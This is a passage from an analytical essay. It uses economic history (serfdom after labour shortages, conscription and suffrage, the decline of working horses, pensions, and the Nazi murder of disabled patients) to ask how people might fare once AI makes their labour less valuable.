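Rulers and landowners have often responded to a shortage of workers by taking away workers' freedom, even though scarcity should let workers ask for more. Domar (1969) explains why in *The Causes of Slavery*.

Suppose a peasant can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land and needs 50 to live. A landowner who wants to hire him has to offer about 100, which leaves the landowner nothing. If the government forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can give him 50 and keep the other 50. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three, and that which two it has depends on politics.

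Russian peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs a hundred years later. The state was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was worth little without people to farm it. Peasants were meanwhile leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga, and landowners competed for those who remained. The government needed the landowners as soldiers, so it gradually bound the peasants to the landowners' estates.

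Domar also works out when an owner would free his slaves. Let P be what a worker produces and W what he costs, with the subscript f for a free worker and s for a slave. The owner gains by freeing them only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s.

If a free worker produces 120 and a slave 90, freeing a slave adds 30 to output. When free workers earn 100 and a slave costs 50 to keep, freeing a slave adds 50 to the owner's costs, more than the extra output is worth, so he keeps his slaves. If the population grows until free workers earn only 60, freeing a slave adds only 10 to his costs, so he frees them. Slaves then "become free provided they stay poor", in Domar's words. In this model, people gain their freedom once their labour is cheap, which also leaves them with little bargaining power.

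Domar admits that his hypothesis fails for England after the Black Death, the plague that arrived there in 1348. Workers became scarce, but serfdom did not return. He suggests that landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other landowners.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, build a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer spends money on coercion, such as guards, armed men or a friendly court. A worker who refuses the job gets her best alternative, minus the harm the employer can do to her before she escapes. Coercion therefore lets him offer worse terms.

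A shortage of workers has two opposing effects on coercion in the model. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers want more effort from each worker and coerce more. It also improves workers' alternatives, which makes them more expensive to hold and reduces coercion. Whether coercion rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. The following numbers are invented.

| | Value of a worker's output | Her best alternative | Gap |
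|---|---|---|---|
| Before a plague | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Afterwards, near towns that hire freely | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Afterwards, with few towns and strong demand for grain | 140 | 70 | 70 |

Coercion falls in the middle row and rises in the bottom one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe after the Black Death resembled the middle row. Eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and western buyers wanted grain, resembled the bottom row.

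Their model also implies that a coerced worker is worse off if she becomes more valuable to her employer, because he then coerces her more. She therefore has a reason to avoid learning skills that only he can use, and even to sabotage his equipment, though skills that would help her elsewhere are worth learning.

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) tested the effect of labour scarcity in Estonia, where written contracts recorded how many days of work serfs owed their lords. Plague killed about 57 per cent of the population in 1710–12. Losses ranged from no one on some manors to every serf on others, and Raster found that features such as soil, population density and distance from roads didn't predict local deaths. He could therefore compare manors within the same parish almost as if the plague had struck at random.

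Lords whose manors lost more people later demanded more work from their serfs. On average, lords demanded about 27 days of work a week for each Haken, a unit of roughly 6 hectares. A typical household held half a Haken or less, and its members and hired hands shared the work. Where a manor's population loss was one standard deviation larger, lords demanded about 2 more days a week per Haken, or about 5 more when Raster used recorded plague deaths to estimate the effect. The increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky would predict.

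Estonia's landowners abolished serfdom in 1816–19, but they evicted many peasants and kept demanding labour for decades, and living standards fell. Elsewhere, a shortage of labour helped workers. Gingerich and Vogler's *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021) argues that where the Black Death killed enough people in Germany, labour became so expensive that serfdom could not survive.

Scarce workers do well when they can leave and employers compete for them. But if landowners can act together and the state will return runaways, scarcity gives landowners a reason to capture workers instead. Migrant workers in the Gulf are in a similar position when their employers can stop them from changing jobs.

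### Votes for soldiers

Mass armies gave governments another reason to need ordinary men. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that rulers who asked millions of people to risk their lives faced demands for representation and for a fair division of the costs of war. It offers no data, but historical evidence supports parts of the argument.

Britain introduced conscription in 1916. Two years later, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and the electorate grew from under 8 million to more than 21 million. Supporters argued that men who had fought could hardly be refused a vote. But campaigners had demanded wider suffrage long before the war, and the Russian Revolution had given governments another reason to make concessions. In a study of suffrage around the world, the political scientist Adam Przeworski found that the threat of revolution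 best explained when poorer men got the vote.

Conscription alone clearly wasn't enough. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814, yet until 1918 its parliamentary elections gave the votes of the rich far more weight. Russia adopted general conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until 1906. An army can punish a conscript who refuses to serve, so he has little more freedom to bargain than a serf.

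The evidence on taxes is stronger. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that top income tax rates rose much more in countries that raised mass armies in the First World War than in countries that didn't. In the United States, the top rate went from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to an argument about fairness, that if the state conscripts the poor to fight, it should also make the rich pay more tax.

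Much of the tax increase did not last. The top American rate fell to 25 per cent by 1925 and rose to 94 per cent during the Second World War. It was still 70 per cent when the draft ended in 1973, but only 28 per cent in 1988. The timing fits the idea that the rich paid more while the state needed mass armies, although slow growth, mobile capital and a change in economic thinking may also have brought taxes down.

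The right to vote lasted much better. Unlike a tax rate, the vote helps people defend what they already have. Britain gave women equal voting rights in 1928, eight years after conscription ended. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam, and kept it there after the draft ended.

But a majority can take the vote from a minority. Black men's service in the Union army was one of the arguments for giving them the vote after the American Civil War. After the federal government stopped enforcing that right, southern states found ways to remove it. Louisiana, where planters still depended on Black labour, had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

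### Horses and tractors

The need for working horses almost disappeared. The United States had more than 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million in 1960, while the number of tractors on its farms rose from under 250,000 to more than 4 million. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many old ones to slaughter.

Horses also competed with people for land. Around 1915, American farmers used some 90 million acres, about a quarter of their cropland, to grow feed for horses and mules. A farmer who bought a tractor could grow food for sale on the land that had fed the horses.

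The economic historian Gregory Clark describes the same change in England, where the number of working horses peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. He points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept a job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Comparative advantage could likewise leave people able to earn some wage alongside a more capable AI, but not enough to live on.

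The number of American horses later recovered to between 6 and 10 million, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and keeping them. That is still much smaller than the population once kept for work, and the owners decide which horses to breed.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own land, vote, organise strikes and foresee their own replacement while they are still needed. The horse is therefore a better guide to what happens when a group's work loses its value than to whether people would let that happen to them.

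### People who no longer work

Modern states support many people who produce little. Rich countries spend an average of around 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions, and roughly another 2 per cent on people who are disabled or too ill to work. If governments looked after people only for their labour or taxes, they would have stopped paying most of this long ago.

One explanation is that pensioners vote, often in greater numbers than younger people. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people into unusually active citizens, who then defended it. But votes can't explain everything. When Britain introduced pensions in 1908, most recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections. And Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as similar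 democracies.

Pensions are also a form of insurance. Workers pay in because they expect to grow old and know that an accident could disable them. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced compulsory old-age and disability insurance in Germany in 1889, partly to draw workers away from socialism, an early case of mass co-optation. Insurance does not explain as well why states support people who were born unable to work and never paid in.

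Kinship helps explain that support. Nearly everyone has elderly parents, and many people have a disabled relative, so even a ruler's closest supporters may want the state to help. Moral belief extends support beyond family, because many taxpayers think the state should also care for a disabled stranger who has no family and can't vote. All four motives usually push in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

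Nazi Germany shows how quickly this protection can fail. In 1940 and 1941 the government murdered 70,273 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes in gas chambers, by the programme's own count. Doctors selected victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do. The programme's statisticians calculated how much food and money the murders would save over ten years. The government could not be voted out, and under its ideology these lives were worthless.

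Relatives and churches protested, and a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, condemned the murders from the pulpit in August 1941. Hitler stopped the gassings that month, perhaps because of the protests. But staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation, and historians estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 people were killed in total. Kinship and moral belief had some force even against a dictatorship, but not enough to save most of the victims.

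### How close are these cases?

The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Case | Could the weaker side force concessions? | Did the stronger side need it? | Did both want the same resources? | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil states | Sometimes, by revolt | Less for work and tax, still for acquiescence | Oil income, rarely land | From good services in Oman to neglect in Equatorial Guinea |
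| Native peoples in the American South | Rarely | Little | Yes, land | Removal of some 70,000 people |
| Herero | Briefly | Yes, for labour | Yes, land and cattle | Most killed, survivors forced to work |
| Estonian serfs after plague | Rarely | Yes, more than before | Yes, land and working time | More forced labour |
| Citizens after mass armies | Yes, by voting | Less as soldiers, still as workers | Yes, tax money | Votes mostly kept, top taxes cut |
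| Working horses | No | Hardly, after the tractor | Yes, cropland | American numbers fell by almost nine tenths |
| Pensioners and disabled people today | Partly, by voting | Little | Yes, public money | Lasting support |
| Disabled people in Nazi Germany | Hardly | Little | Yes, food and hospital beds | Mass murder |

The removals in the American South and the murder of disabled people in Germany are closer precedents than the oil state, because the stronger side had little use for its victims and wanted their possessions or the resources they consumed. But racism or eugenics also drove both, so we can't tell from them how a ruler without such beliefs would have acted. Horses pass all four tests most clearly, but they had no rights or institutions to lose.

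Pensioners today use far more of their countries' resources than German patients did, and they still receive support. The people who pay for them are their children, who expect to grow old too. An AI would have no elderly parents and no old age to insure against, so moral concern is the motive for supporting pensioners that it could most plausibly share.
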